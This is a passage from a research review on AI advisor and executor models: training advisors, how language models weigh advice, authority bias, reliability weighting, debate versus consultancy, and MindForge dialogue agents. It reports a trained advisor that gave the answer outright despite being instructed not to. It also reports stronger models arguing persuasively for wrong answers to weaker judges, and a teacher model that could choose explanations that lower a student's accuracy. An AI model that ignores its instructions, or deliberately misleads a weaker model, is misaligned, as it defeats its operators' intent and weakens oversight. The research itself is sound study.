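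This is harder in a search task, where the executor has to collect evidence before anyone can answer. But once the evidence is in the transcript, the advisor can read the answer there. During training on MuSiQue, the advisor was instructed not to answer the question. Yet in one DeepDive example, the trained advisor told the executor to submit the exact title of a scientific paper. In a shop example, it named the function to call and the item number to enter.

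The executor had already retrieved the paper's title, and the advisor added the judgement that the evidence was sufficient. In another attempt, the untrained Qwen3-4B advisor saw equivalent evidence and recommended checking an author's affiliation. The executor then used up its budget without submitting a title. In such a case, there is little difference between giving guidance and giving the answer.

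A further experiment suggests that the advisor had partly learned the task itself. When Polezhaev and colleagues trained the executor directly on MuSiQue with supplied passages, it scored 49.69% without an advisor, slightly more than the original executor scored with one. Adding the original advisor to this trained executor raised the score by only two points, probably because the executor had already learned much of what that advisor could tell it. But a new advisor, trained alongside the improved executor, raised success to 63.56%, so advice can still help after direct training has stopped producing gains.

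The method takes a lot of computation because it has to restart every task 16 times from the same point. Restarting a search through fixed documents only requires repeating the earlier steps, but restarting a coding task also requires restoring files and running programs.

### Skill at advising and skill at the task

In *How to Train Your Advisor*, Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained small models to advise larger ones, the reverse of the usual arrangement. Their method, Advisor Models, also rewards the advisor based on the executor's result. The advisor can give advice before the executor starts, after a first attempt, or at regular intervals during a long task.

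On a test of tax calculations, GPT-4.1 mini was right 64.8% of the time without advice. Its accuracy fell to 52.0% with advice from a small untrained model, but rose to 76.8% after that advisor was trained. The same trained advisor raised GPT-5's accuracy from 31.2% to 53.6%, although it hadn't been trained with GPT-5. The test used only 25 tax cases, and Asawa and colleagues can't explain why GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4.1 mini without advice.

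A weaker model can therefore give useful advice to a stronger one, but this doesn't show whether the advisor is skilled at advising or just knows more about the task. In another experiment, the advisor had to help GPT-4o mini write reviews of the length each user preferred, which the executor had no way of knowing. Before training, the advisor invented preferences, recommending 500 to 600 words for a user who wanted ten. Training taught it the real preferences, and the average score reached 0.94 out of 1. The trained advisor helped because it had this information, which any model that knew the preferences could have passed on.

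Training an advisor did not help when it had nothing new to learn. On a set of mathematics problems, for example, training a 7-billion-parameter advisor did not significantly improve GPT-4o mini's results. Asawa and colleagues got better results from training the executor itself when they could. On translation from Kalamang, a language with very few written sources, a trained advisor achieved about 70% of the gain from training the executor directly.

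Software repair gives a clearer example of skill at advising. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 61.2% of the problems alone, in an average of 19.1 steps. With an untrained advisor, it took only 13.7 steps, but its success rate fell to 52.6%. With the trained advisor, it took 14.4 steps and still solved 61.2%. The trained advisor later reduced Gemini 3 Pro's steps from 31.7 to 26.3, again without affecting its success rate.

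Training changed the advice itself. For one problem, the untrained advisor wrote a four-part plan with sample code, based on guesses about unopened files. The trained advisor gave a single command to search the code for the relevant term. The executor could run it immediately, and the result would show where to look next.

A model that can do a task also won't necessarily give good advice about it. In the programming experiments by Ambati and colleagues, a 14-billion-parameter teacher lowered the success rate of the 7-billion-parameter student, even though the teacher could solve the problems itself. Teachers with 32 and 72 billion parameters raised it by about 30 and 40 points. Ambati and colleagues suspect that the smaller teacher could not explain its reasoning in a form the student could use.

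The best evidence that advising is a separate skill from doing the task comes from Caddie's customer-service tests, where the advisor had no training on the tasks. Before its training, Qwen3-4B completed 44.69% of the shop tasks as an executor. After it was trained as an advisor on MuSiQue, its advice raised the stronger Qwen3.8-27B's score on the same tasks from 50.31% to 58.12%. Some of that gain may come from having a second model review the work, because advice from the untrained Qwen3-4B also raised the score, to 53.75%.

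## Tests of how far to trust an answer

An executor can over-rely on its advisor by following bad advice, or under-rely on it by rejecting good advice. The cost of each mistake depends on how often the two models disagree and which of them is then right. Let g be the share of questions that only the advisor gets right, and h the share that only the executor gets right. On questions with two possible answers,

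accuracy of the pair = executor's accuracy + (share of good advice accepted × g) − (share of bad advice accepted × h)

where good advice corrects a wrong answer and bad advice contradicts a right one. Take the executor that is right 60% of the time and the advisor that is right 85% of the time, with independent errors. In every 100 questions, only the advisor is right on 34 and only the executor on 9. An executor that accepts 80% of the good advice and 40% of the bad scores 60 + 27.2 − 3.6 = 83.6%. A more stubborn one that accepts 40% of the good advice and 10% of the bad scores 72.7%.

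The difference g − h always equals the gap in accuracy between the two models. A stronger advisor therefore corrects the executor more often than it misleads it, so ignoring good advice usually does more harm than following bad advice, unless a single piece of bad advice can do great damage. But many experiments give a model only wrong advice, so a model that ignores all advice gets a perfect score.

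### How far people move towards advice

Psychologists have studied advice-taking mostly with numerical estimates. A person makes an estimate, sees an advisor's estimate and may then revise. The usual measure is

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

The weight of advice is the change in a person's estimate divided by the difference between the advice and their first estimate. If someone first guesses that a repair will take 10 hours, hears an advisor say 20 and settles on 13, the weight is 3/10, or 0.3. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. The measure is unreliable when the advice is close to the first estimate. For example, someone who moves from 10 hours to 12 after hearing 11 gets a weight of 2.

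*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. On average, people moved their estimates 32% of the way towards the advice when the advisor's description suggested it would be poor, 37% when the description was neutral, and 48% when it suggested the advice would be good. The best way to combine two independent, equally good estimates is to average them, which means moving 50% of the way. People therefore gave even advisors described as good slightly less weight than an equal deserves. One proposed reason is that people know the reasons for their own estimate but not for the advisor's.

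The ideal weight on advice rises with the advisor's accuracy. If the two estimates are independent and have no systematic bias, it equals the variance of the person's own errors divided by the sum of the person's and the advisor's error variances. If the advisor's errors are typically half as large as the person's, their variance is a quarter as large, so the ideal weight is 1 / (1 + 0.25), or 80%.

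Experiments on language models mostly measure how often a model changes its answer, or how much its confidence changes, because some answers can't be partly changed. For example, a coding agent that has to choose between two modules can't move 30% of the way from one to the other.

### Contrary advice and the model's own earlier answer

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's reaction to advice with the Bayesian calculation described earlier. Gemma 3 12B chose between two possible latitudes for a city. The researchers then told it what another model had supposedly answered and how accurate that model was, from 50% to 100%. They let it see its own first answer in half the trials and replaced that answer with "xx" in the other half. They measured its confidence from the probabilities it gave each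 option, after calibrating them.

When the advice contradicted the model's first answer, the model switched 85.0% of the time if that answer was hidden and 39.2% of the time if it was visible. Seeing the answer gave the model no new evidence, so it should not have affected how often the model switched.

On a question with two options, a model should switch to an advisor's contrary answer if its confidence in its own answer is lower than the advisor's accuracy. With its answer hidden, Gemma switched far too readily. When the advisor was 50% accurate, and so only guessing, Gemma switched more than half the time whenever its confidence was below 77%. That threshold rose to 92% for an advisor that was 60% accurate and 96% for one that was 70% accurate. On average, contrary advice moved Gemma's confidence 2.6 times as far as Bayes' rule allows, while agreeing advice moved it about the right amount.

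The two tendencies partly cancel out when the first answer is visible, as it normally is in an executor's transcript. But this doesn't make the result reliable, because a model's tendency to keep its answer doesn't depend on whether the answer is right. GPT-4o and o1-preview also stuck to answers they could see. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model did not follow the advice at all.

Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, measured how often four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters gave up right answers and corrected wrong ones after seeing other answers. Each model answered a question, read the answers of six simulated peers, and answered again. The models gave up 15.6% of their right answers when the peers were divided and 62.9% when all six agreed on the same wrong answer. The share of wrong answers they corrected rose much less, from 32.7% with divided peers to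 51.5% when all six were right. The questions that a model first got wrong were probably harder, which may explain some of the difference. The peers also gave no reasons, so a model that couldn't solve the problem could rely only on their votes.

The models behind these averages behaved very differently. Qwen2.5-7B abandoned 95.5% of its right answers when all the peers were wrong and corrected 98.2% of its wrong ones when all the peers were right, so it almost always followed a unanimous group, right or wrong. Gemma-2-9B abandoned 18.4% and corrected 5.0%. Neither model was good at telling good advice from bad. Asking the models to reconsider after the discussion made them less willing to change their answers in general, which reduces over-reliance but increases under-reliance.

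### Labels, tone and reasons

An executor usually receives advice as the output of a tool, and the surrounding software can label it as coming from an expert or a verified source. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) tested how such labels affect models' answers to trivia questions. When a single note attributed a wrong answer to a "verified source", seven of eight models each changed between 45% and 88% of their right answers. The exception was Gemini 3.1 Pro. In most of the models, the same wrong answer had less effect when it came from a user who claimed to be an expert.

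Kumar and Chopra also looked inside some of the models. They found one pattern of internal activity linked to agreeing with a source and another linked to agreeing with a user, and removed each in turn. In Qwen3.5-27B, removing the source pattern reduced agreement with wrong sources by 70 percentage points and agreement with wrong users by 17. Removing the user pattern reduced agreement with wrong sources by 11 points and agreement with wrong users by 42. A developer who has trained a model not to flatter its users therefore can't assume that it will also question its advisor.

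Many studies change the label on the advice's source and the wording of the advice together. In *Position Matters More Than Channel*, Ni (2026) varied them separately, using Qwen3.5-27B and multiple-choice questions that it had answered correctly in all seven screening tests. The advice was a short note naming the wrong option that the model was most likely to choose. Attributing the note to an authority instead of another participant raised the error rate by about 10 points. Writing "The answer is B" instead of "I think the answer is probably B, but I am not sure" raised it by 16 points. If the note also contained a false argument, the increases were about 25 and 27 points respectively. Whether the authority was a professor or the organiser of the session made little difference.

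Other studies found weaker effects from labels. Qu and colleagues found that calling one of the peers a "team leader" or similar had a much smaller effect than agreement among the peers. Ni cites a study of 14 models by Seo and others, in which a confident tone and an external source mattered most and claims of expertise barely mattered. The evidence that tone has an effect is therefore more consistent than the evidence that titles do. An advisor that states its guesses as firmly as its conclusions makes it harder for the executor to weigh them properly.

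The harm also depended on where the advice appeared in the prompt. A note without an argument did the most harm just before the model answered, where it raised the error rate to 21.7%, compared with 10.9% in the system message that opens the prompt. When the note included a false argument, it did the most harm before the question, with an error rate of 67.2%, and the least after the answer options, with 40.4%. A model that reads the argument first may interpret the question in light of it, but Ni did not test this explanation.

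Ni then measured both kinds of mistake on harder questions, which the model had answered correctly in only three to five of the seven screening tests. In some trials, the conversation already included the model's own reasoning and answer when the advice arrived.

| Advice | Nothing before it | Own reasoning before it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer only: right answers given up | 27.6% | 1.9% |
| Wrong answer with a false argument: right answers given up | 40.2% | 20.5% |
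| Right answer only: wrong answers corrected | 80.2% | 23.3% |
| Right answer with a true argument: wrong answers corrected | 95.0% | 71.4% |

When the model could see its own reasoning, it nearly stopped following wrong answers given without reasoning, but it also rejected most right ones given that way. The same reasoning had a similar protective effect when Ni presented it as another participant's work, so the effect was not simply a preference for the model's own answer. Without any advice, the model corrected its answers 21.4% of the time with nothing in view and 8.5% of the time with its own reasoning in view, so part of the difference comes from a general tendency to keep answers unchanged.

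Reasons helped to overcome this reluctance. When the model could see its own work, as an executor nearly always can, a true argument tripled the share of wrong answers it corrected. A false argument also misled it more often, but Claude Opus 5.5 had written the false arguments to be as persuasive as possible, so an advisor's ordinary mistakes may be less convincing. If a stronger advisor is right more often than the executor, asking it for reasons will probably help more than it hurts. These figures come from one model with extended thinking switched off, and Ni points out that models differ enormously. The same kind of note that changed 45% of this model's right answers in Kumar and Chopra's test changed fewer than 1% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

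### Setting the weight inside the model

Developers can also control how much weight a model gives an answer while processing it. *Decoding with Limited Teacher Supervision Requires Understanding When to Trust the Teacher* (Ok, Ryu and Lee, 2024) describes an early example. A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and then choosing one. In this method, a small model combines its own probabilities with a large model's for the first few tokens of the answer, then finishes alone from the better start.

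Combining the small and large models' token probabilities resembles applying a weight of advice. Suppose the small model gives a token a probability of 30% and the large model gives it 60%. A weight of 0.5 produces 45%, a weight of 1 copies the large model, and a weight of 1.5 goes past it to 75%. Ok and colleagues found that no fixed degree of trust worked well enough. The small model had to overtrust the large one in some cases and disregard it in others, depending on the small model's confidence. This method needs the large model's probabilities, but an advisor normally returns only text.

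BaRe-Mem, the memory of advisors' reliability mentioned earlier, works with text answers and learns from experience how far to trust each advisor. Feng and colleagues tested it with six advisors and a central model that gives the final answer. BaRe-Mem works in four steps.

First, the central model reads the question together with each advisor's answer. BaRe-Mem takes numbers from the model's internal activity that represent the question and the answer. It uses them to calculate a score for each answer:

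score = reliability of this advisor on similar questions + reliability of answers like this one + a constant

The first term allows an advisor to be good at mathematics but poor at history. The central model's unaided answer is scored the same way.

Second, BaRe-Mem learns from outcomes. When someone verifies an answer, it counts as +1 if it was right and −1 if it was wrong, and Bayesian linear regression adjusts the terms of the score to fit. The estimated probability that an answer is right is

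p = Φ(μ / √(1 + v))

where μ is the predicted score, v is the uncertainty about it, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. In a simplified version with a single advisor and no information about the questions, p starts at 50%. It rises to 66% after one right answer and 72% after two, then falls to 59% if the third is wrong. Each new outcome corrects a smaller share of the prediction error (a half, then a third, then a quarter), because the memory has more evidence behind it.

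Third, BaRe-Mem changes the central model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier piece of text affects what the model writes next. It multiplies the attention weight on an advisor's answer by

(p / highest p among the advisors)^γ

before the weights are rescaled to add up to one. If the best advisor has an estimate of 90%, another has 45% and γ is 2, the second advisor's answer gets a quarter of the attention weight it would otherwise have had. The best advisor's answer keeps its full weight, however poor that advisor is.

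The fourth step deals with this weakness by comparing two estimates, the model's accuracy alone, κ, and its accuracy with advice:

accuracy with advice = T × ρ + (1 − T) × (κ − δ)

T is the highest reliability estimate among the advisors. The model's accuracy is ρ with trustworthy advice, and δ lower than its accuracy alone with untrustworthy advice. BaRe-Mem learns ρ and δ from past consultations. If ρ is 90%, δ is 30 points and the model is 70% accurate alone, it uses advice only if T is at least 60%. With the same ρ and δ, T must be at least 75% if the model is 80% accurate alone.

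The model decides whether to use the advisors' answers only after receiving them, because the estimate T depends on what they contain. BaRe-Mem therefore doesn't save the cost of asking for advice.

### BaRe-Mem with unreliable advisors

Feng and colleagues used nine benchmarks in two groups. The first covered school mathematics, programming and questions about supplied passages. The second was harder for the models and covered physical common sense, general knowledge, science, complex reasoning and language understanding. They then replaced a growing share of the advisors' answers with fluent but wrong ones. The table gives Qwen3-14B's accuracy on the harder group when it was the central model.

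| Method | No answers replaced | Half replaced | All replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 66.5% | 66.5% | 66.5% |
| Reads all the advisors' answers | 69.8% | 60.4% | 50.6% |
| Majority vote, including its own answer | 66.4% | 33.6% | 2.8% |
| Two rounds of debate | 69.2% | 62.6% | 55.4% |
| BaRe-Mem, always uses advice | 75.6% | 69.5% | 54.7% |
| BaRe-Mem, complete | 76.1% | 71.6% | 68.6% |

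In the version that always uses advice, the attention step added about 6 points when the advisors were honest and 9 when half their answers were wrong. When all the answers were wrong, ranking the advisors helped little, and choosing to work alone prevented most of the damage. The complete system used advice on 90% of questions when no answers had been replaced with wrong ones, and on 21% when all had.

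On the easier group, it still used advice for 85% of questions even when all the answers had been replaced. This did no harm, because the central model scored about the same with wrong advice as with none. Across six central models, BaRe-Mem with honest advisors raised scores by 7 to 12 points over working alone on the harder group and by 4 to 14 on the easier one.

Most of the advisors were weaker than the central model on most of the benchmarks, so these gains did not come from a stronger model's knowledge. On five of the six harder benchmarks, at least one of the six advisors had the right answer for more than 90% of the questions, and BaRe-Mem was good at finding that answer. When an executor has a single strong advisor, the attention step does nothing because there are no other advisors to choose from. The executor only has to decide whether to use the advice or work alone.

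BaRe-Mem also overestimates how reliable bad advisors are. When every answer was wrong, its reliability estimates stayed around 20%. This follows from the formula, because the predicted score of an advisor that is always wrong approaches −1, and Φ(−1) is 16%. Because the method reads and changes the central model's internal activity, developers can't use it with a commercial model that is available only through a text interface.

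### When nobody checks the outcome

BaRe-Mem needs few verified outcomes. Feng and colleagues report clear gains when it learned from fewer than 1% of the questions, or about 170. Without any, every estimate stays at one half, so all advisors receive equal attention. ρ and δ also stay at their starting values, so the comparison in the fourth step gives the same result for every question, and the model would either always use advice or never use it.

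An executor could check the outcomes itself, but it may not do this well. In another experiment, Feng and colleagues had a lead model send parts of a question to different workers and try another worker whenever it rejected an answer. Five of the six lead models completed 1.5 to 3.0 percentage points more tasks when they checked answers themselves than with no checking, and the sixth completed slightly fewer. Checking against the known answers added another 12 to 14 points. BaRe-Mem still learned from the true outcomes afterwards, so the experiment doesn't show how well it would learn from a model's own mistaken judgments.

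Another possibility is to judge an advisor by how often it agrees with the executor. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) describes an experiment on whether people can do this. Participants made simple visual judgements and saw the opinions of virtual advisors, and one group never learned which answers were right. The paper compares two ways of learning about advisors without that feedback, one that uses only the rate of agreement and one that also uses the person's confidence before seeing the advice.

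A weak executor can learn very little about an advisor from how often they agree. On questions with two options, an executor that is right 60% of the time agrees with an advisor that is right 85% of the time on 57% of questions, and with an advisor that guesses on 50% of them. It would need about 200 answers before that difference exceeded two standard errors. An executor that is right 95% of the time would agree with the same two advisors on 81.5% and 50% of questions, and could tell them apart after about ten answers. A weak executor that knows which questions it finds easy can get closer to the stronger executor's performance by counting agreement only on those questions.

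The method can fail when the executor and advisor tend to be wrong on the same questions. If the 60% executor and the 85% advisor are both wrong on 12% of questions instead of 6%, they agree on 69%. A perfect advisor would agree with this executor on only 60%, so an executor that assumed independent errors would estimate its advisor's accuracy at more than 100%.

### Training a model to accept and resist

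Training can also teach a model to handle advice better, provided that it covers both when to resist advice and when to accept it. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) compared three kinds of training on Llama and other models of that time. One taught a model to resist being talked out of right answers, another taught it to accept being talked out of wrong ones, and persuasion-balanced training taught it both. The test contained equal numbers of the two situations.

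Models trained only to resist persuasion got better at keeping right answers but could no longer accept corrections. Training them only to accept persuasion had roughly the opposite effect. Persuasion-balanced training gave the best overall accuracy. Training data from models with 7 and 8 billion parameters also improved the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

The paper also paired that model with the 8-billion-parameter version in a discussion. The team's accuracy depended on which model spoke first without balanced training, but with it the team did well in either order. An executor and its advisor are a similar pair, since the executor has usually committed to an approach before the advisor replies.

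One-sided training is still a risk. Ni cites a 2026 study by Ma and others, which found that training models to resist flattery and pressure can also make them worse at accepting justified corrections.

### An advisor that argues for the wrong answer

A mistaken advisor may argue fluently and in detail for the wrong answer, and a weaker executor may be unable to find the flaw. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) studied this problem with a weaker model as the judge, which had to choose an answer to a question about a text it could not read. In the consultancy setup, the judge questioned one stronger model that had read the text and defended an assigned answer, right or wrong. In the debate setup, two stronger models defended opposing answers.

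Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. With debate, they were right 75.6% of the time, compared with 92.5% for an expert judge that could read the text.

The effect of the stronger models' skill matters more to anyone who chooses or trains an advisor. The researchers made the models more persuasive, for example by generating several arguments and keeping the one most likely to win over a judge. This made judgements more accurate in debate but less accurate in consultancy. The paper suggests that ordinary training had already made the models good at defending right answers and poor at defending wrong ones, so making them more persuasive mostly improved their arguments for wrong answers. In a debate, an opponent can expose a weak argument, but a judge with only one consultant has to find the weakness alone.

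An executor that consults one advisor is in the same position as that judge, although its advisor normally tries to give the right answer. The result suggests being careful about what an advisor's training rewards. Caddie rewards advice when the executor goes on to succeed, so an advisor gets no reward for persuading the executor to make a mistake. If training rewarded advice only for being followed, it would reward persuasion whether or not the advice was right.

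An operator could copy the debate format by asking a second advisor to argue against the first, at roughly twice the price. How much this helps probably depends on the task. In the experiment, the stronger models had information that the judge lacked, and each could point out what the other had left out. If the executor has the same files as both advisors but is worse at reasoning about them, it may find the second argument as hard to assess as the first. A coding agent may then do better to ask both advisors for a test whose result would show which of them is right, and run it.

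## Learning through dialogue: in-context distillation and perspective-taking

In a conversation, an advisor can find out what the executor has misunderstood before giving advice. This requires perspective-taking, which means representing what the other party knows, believes and wants, and using this to ask, explain or interpret. Some researchers also see such conversations as a way to teach the weaker model. In-context distillation teaches the weaker model through text it reads, such as a dialogue or stored notes, without changing its weights.

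*MindForge* (Lică, Colle and colleagues, 2024) combines the two ideas in agents that play Minecraft, a video game in which players dig up blocks and make tools from them. It builds on Voyager, an earlier Minecraft agent in which GPT-4 chooses tasks, writes code to carry them out and saves the code that works. When smaller models replaced GPT-4, Voyager usually failed even to collect a block of dirt. Some failures came from faulty code and others from false beliefs about the game.

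### From a failed attempt to a corrected belief

In MindForge, a belief is a piece of text that a language model writes and the software includes in later prompts. The software organises an agent's beliefs with a graph that links percepts, beliefs, desires and actions. Percepts, which are what the agent observes, shape its beliefs. Beliefs and desires together lead to actions, which are programs that control the player.

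An agent that has to collect a block of dirt might observe its surroundings and write down how it thinks the task works. In one published example, a weak agent believed it was mining grass blocks and needed a tool. An agent that believes this may look for a tool when it could just dig.

When the attempt fails, the agent asks its partner for help through the game's chat, and the two exchange six messages. An agent that receives a message first updates its model of its partner, which has the same parts as its model of itself. It then calls its language model a second time to describe the situation from the partner's point of view, including what the partner probably needs, before writing a reply. In the dirt example, the stronger agent explained that dirt blocks don't require tools.

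After the conversation, the weak agent's language model turns it into new beliefs about the task and the partner. The agent then tries again with the corrected beliefs in its prompt. In the main tests, it had four attempts at each task, with a round of conversation between attempts.

The agent has three memories:

- Semantic memory holds general beliefs about the game. One entry stated that mining a wood log requires an axe, and after a conversation it stated that the agent should punch the tree with its bare hands.
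- Episodic memory holds failed attempts and details about partners from past conversations. Before a new attempt, the software finds the five most relevant failures and gives the agent a summary of them.
- Procedural memory holds code that worked, as in Voyager.

A strong partner doesn't always correct a false belief. In another published conversation about mining a log, the weak agent mentioned that it might need an axe. GPT-4 told it to make one from planks and sticks, which have to be made from a log. In an example of perspective-taking from the same kind of task, the stronger agent wrote that its partner "knows" an axe is necessary. The stronger agent had recorded this false belief as knowledge, so it had no reason to correct it.

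MindForge agents always attempt a task before they ask for help. Ambati and colleagues had 7-billion-parameter student models question a larger teacher, and found that the best time for an attempt depended on the subject. In mathematics, a Qwen student solved about 7 percentage points more problems on average when it made an attempt and received comments on it before asking its first question. In programming, the benefit of an initial attempt soon faded, and an attempt partway through the dialogue worked better. Ambati and colleagues suggest that when a programming dialogue starts in the wrong direction, several later turns can go wrong too.

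### What the architecture and the advisor each added

Lică and colleagues ran 24 trials per condition, so one trial changes the success rate by about 4 percentage points. In the table, each success rate with a partner is the rate without one plus the gain they reported for that partner. These models all date from 2023 or 2024.

| Condition | Mistral-7B, dirt | Mixtral-8x7B, dirt | Llama 3.1-8B, dirt | Mistral-7B, wood | Mixtral-8x7B, wood | Llama 3.1-8B, wood |
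|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager, no partner | 7% | 27% | 4% | 4% | 27% | 7% |
| MindForge, no partner | 37.5% | 29% | 12.5% | 33% | 50% | 7% |
| MindForge, partner of the same model | 33% | 29% | 4% | 21% | 46% | 7% |
| MindForge, Llama 3.1-70B partner | 46% | not tested | not tested | 42% | not tested | not tested |
| MindForge, GPT-4 partner | 54% | 67% | 17% | 46% | 71% | 12.5% |
| MindForge, human partner | 83% | 87% | 58% | not tested | not tested | not tested |

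Most of Mistral-7B's improvement on the dirt task came from changing the architecture from Voyager to MindForge, which raised its success rate from 7% to 37.5%. Adding GPT-4 as a partner raised it by about 16 points more. Mixtral's improvement on dirt came mostly from GPT-4, which added 37.5 points, while the new architecture added only about 2. On the wood task, the architecture and GPT-4 each raised Mixtral's success rate by a little over 20 points.

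These comparisons are imprecise. With GPT-4's help, Mistral-7B went from nine successes on dirt to thirteen, a difference that could easily be chance. Mixtral's rise from seven to sixteen is much harder to explain by chance. Some of the Voyager figures, such as 7% and 27%, don't match any whole number of successes in 24 trials, so they may come from a different number of trials.

The experiments also don't show which part of the architecture helped Mistral-7B. Lică and colleagues removed episodic memory from the other two models, Mixtral and Llama, which changed each result by only about one trial. Mixtral did slightly worse on both tasks, while Llama did slightly better on the dirt task.

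When a model talked with another copy of itself, success stayed the same or fell in all six comparisons. This suggests that the models paired with GPT-4 benefited from GPT-4's knowledge, not just from writing more text between attempts.

GPT-4 collected dirt and wood in every trial when it did the tasks itself under Voyager. On dirt, its advice closed about a quarter of the gap to its own performance for Mistral-7B, about half for Mixtral and only 5% for Llama. The human expert's advice closed much more of the gap, although GPT-4 also had all the knowledge the task required. But the expert was one of the paper's authors, and the paper implies that the expert could see the agent's beliefs, while GPT-4 had to infer them from the chat. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the human was better at giving advice or just had more information about the agent.

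Two average gains reported in the paper's text differ from the averages over its three models. The 57.85 points reported for the human expert is Mixtral's gain alone, and the three-model average is about 50. The 16.1 points reported for GPT-4 on dirt is close to Mistral-7B's gain, and the three-model average is about 19.

More conversation was also associated with higher success rates on harder tasks. With GPT-4 as its partner, Llama 3.1-70B mined iron in 41% of trials without a conversation and in 62% with three rounds. Its success rate for crafting a pickaxe rose from 20% to 45%.

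In a longer test, agents tried to progress from wooden to stone to iron tools, with three runs per condition. Working alone under MindForge, Llama 3.1-70B reached stone tools in two runs and never reached iron tools. With a stronger partner, it reached stone tools in all three runs and iron tools in two. However, it reached wooden tools sooner under Voyager, after an average of 19 rounds of prompting, compared with 50 under MindForge when working alone and 62 with a partner.

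Lică and colleagues also trained Mistral-7B on Minecraft manuals and records of GPT-4 playing the game. The trained model still collected dirt in only 7% of trials and wood in 12.5%. It wrote longer outputs and followed instructions less well. The researchers tried only a few versions of one training method, so these results don't show that dialogue is better than training in general.

### Pairs without an expert, and asking by choice

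Two weak agents could benefit from talking to each other if GPT-4 had instructed them first. The success rate of Mixtral pairs prepared this way rose from 62% to 79% after seven rounds of conversation with each other. Lică and colleagues compare this to the Condorcet jury theorem, which states that a majority vote becomes more reliable as a group grows if its members vote independently and each is right more than half the time. Agents that influence each other in conversation are not independent, so the theorem doesn't explain the result. The pairs also had more chances to succeed if they made another attempt after each round, as in the main tests.

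In another test, the weak agent could start a conversation whenever it was uncertain, without waiting for a failure. Mistral-7B never asked. Its success rates were the same under both rules, rising from 37% to 54% over three rounds, so it presumably still received help after failed attempts. An executor that is too confident to ask can still use advice if failure triggers a consultation. That works in Minecraft, where the software can check whether the agent has collected the dirt, but many tasks lack such a clear signal.

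### Whether perspective-taking makes advice better

To find out whether perspective-taking itself helped, Lică and colleagues removed that step from conversations between GPT-4 and Mixtral about collecting dirt.

| Rounds of conversation | With perspective-taking | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29% | 29% |
| 1 | 42% | 37% |
| 2 | 61% | 50% |
| 3 | 67% | 54% |

After three rounds, success was 13 points higher with the perspective-taking step than without it, a difference of three trials. Conversation without the step still raised success by 25 points, about two thirds of the full gain. Perspective-taking seems to help, but the test is too small to be sure.

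Researchers already had evidence that language models often fail to separate the information they have from what someone else knows. *Think Twice* (Wilf, Lee et al., 2023) gives the example of a woman who fills a customer's cup with whole milk and doesn't see a man replace it with oat milk. When asked which drink she thinks the customer received, a model often names the one with oat milk. Wilf and colleagues first asked the model which events the woman knew about, then had it answer from those events alone. On false-belief questions from one benchmark, GPT-4 was 88% accurate with this method, compared with 74% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. In a test with GPT-3.5, the method was much less effective when both steps were in a single prompt.

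MindForge uses a more structured version of this method, but the structure added little. After three rounds of conversation, agents using the structured version succeeded in one more trial on each task than agents using an unstructured version based on *Think Twice*. They crafted a pickaxe in 45% of trials rather than 41%, and mined iron in 62% rather than 58%.

### Predicting which explanations will help

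An advisor can also use a model of the executor to decide which questions to explain. *Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?* (Saha, Hase and Bansal, 2023) tested this with the Flan-T5 and LLaMA models, which are now very old. A teacher model could explain only a fixed share of a set of questions. For those questions, the student answered using the teacher's explanation instead of its own reasoning.

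On yes/no questions that require several facts, LLaMA-7B alone answered 61.1% correctly and LLaMA-65B answered 77.6% correctly. When LLaMA-7B received LLaMA-65B's explanations for every question, it scored 69.4%, which closed half the gap between the two models. Human explanations raised its score to 81.2%.

To choose what to explain, the teacher saw a few examples of the student's answers with and without help. For each new question, it then predicted the student's confidence in the right answer in both situations:

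expected utility = predicted confidence with the explanation − predicted confidence without it

Suppose the teacher predicts that an explanation would raise the student's confidence from 30% to 80% on one question and from 85% to 90% on another, but lower it from 70% to 50% on a third. The expected utilities are these changes, 0.5, 0.05 and −0.2, so the teacher should explain the first question and not the third. Expected utility corresponds to the improvement q − p in the asking rule, except that the teacher estimates it instead of the executor.

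When a Flan-T5 teacher explained the 20% of questions with the highest expected utility, its student's accuracy rose from 58.5% to 67.8%. Explaining a random 20% raised it to only 60.4%, and explaining every question raised it to 63.0%, because some explanations made the student's answers worse. The teacher had the right answers when it chose the questions, and the student scored only 62.3% when the teacher had to rely on its own answers. LLaMA-65B, a stronger teacher, did better without the right answers, raising LLaMA-7B's score to 66.2% by choosing which 20% of questions to explain, compared with 62.3% for random choice.

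Adapting the wording to the student had a smaller effect. Saha and colleagues showed the teacher human explanations that had corrected the student's mistakes and prompted it to write similar ones. With 20% of questions explained, LLaMA-7B's score rose by a further 2.4 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). The adapted explanations tended to be shorter and simpler. One question asked whether Boolean algebra is enough to program a computer. The student answered wrongly when the ordinary explanation defined Boolean algebra and a computer program, but correctly when the adapted one stated that Boolean algebra is used in programming. Adapted explanations may therefore help partly because they state something closer to the answer.

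A teacher that can predict where its explanations will help can also predict where they will do harm. When the Flan-T5 teacher chose to explain the questions with the lowest expected utility, the student's accuracy fell from 58.5% to 50.8%, about the same as guessing. The explanations were ordinary, so the harm came from the choice of questions. In a separate test, the teacher imitated explanations that contained false facts. This lowered accuracy by up to 3 points compared with honest explanations, but the student still did better than it had alone. The student could not reject an explanation in either test, so these results don't show how easily a bad advisor could mislead an executor that can check its advice.

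### Do newer models need to be told to take a perspective?

Newer models may already reason about what a learner knows without special instructions. Harootonian, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested this with a puzzle in *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* A learner moves through a network of points and collects rewards, but knows only some of the connections. The teacher sees the whole network and the route the learner took, and can reveal one connection.

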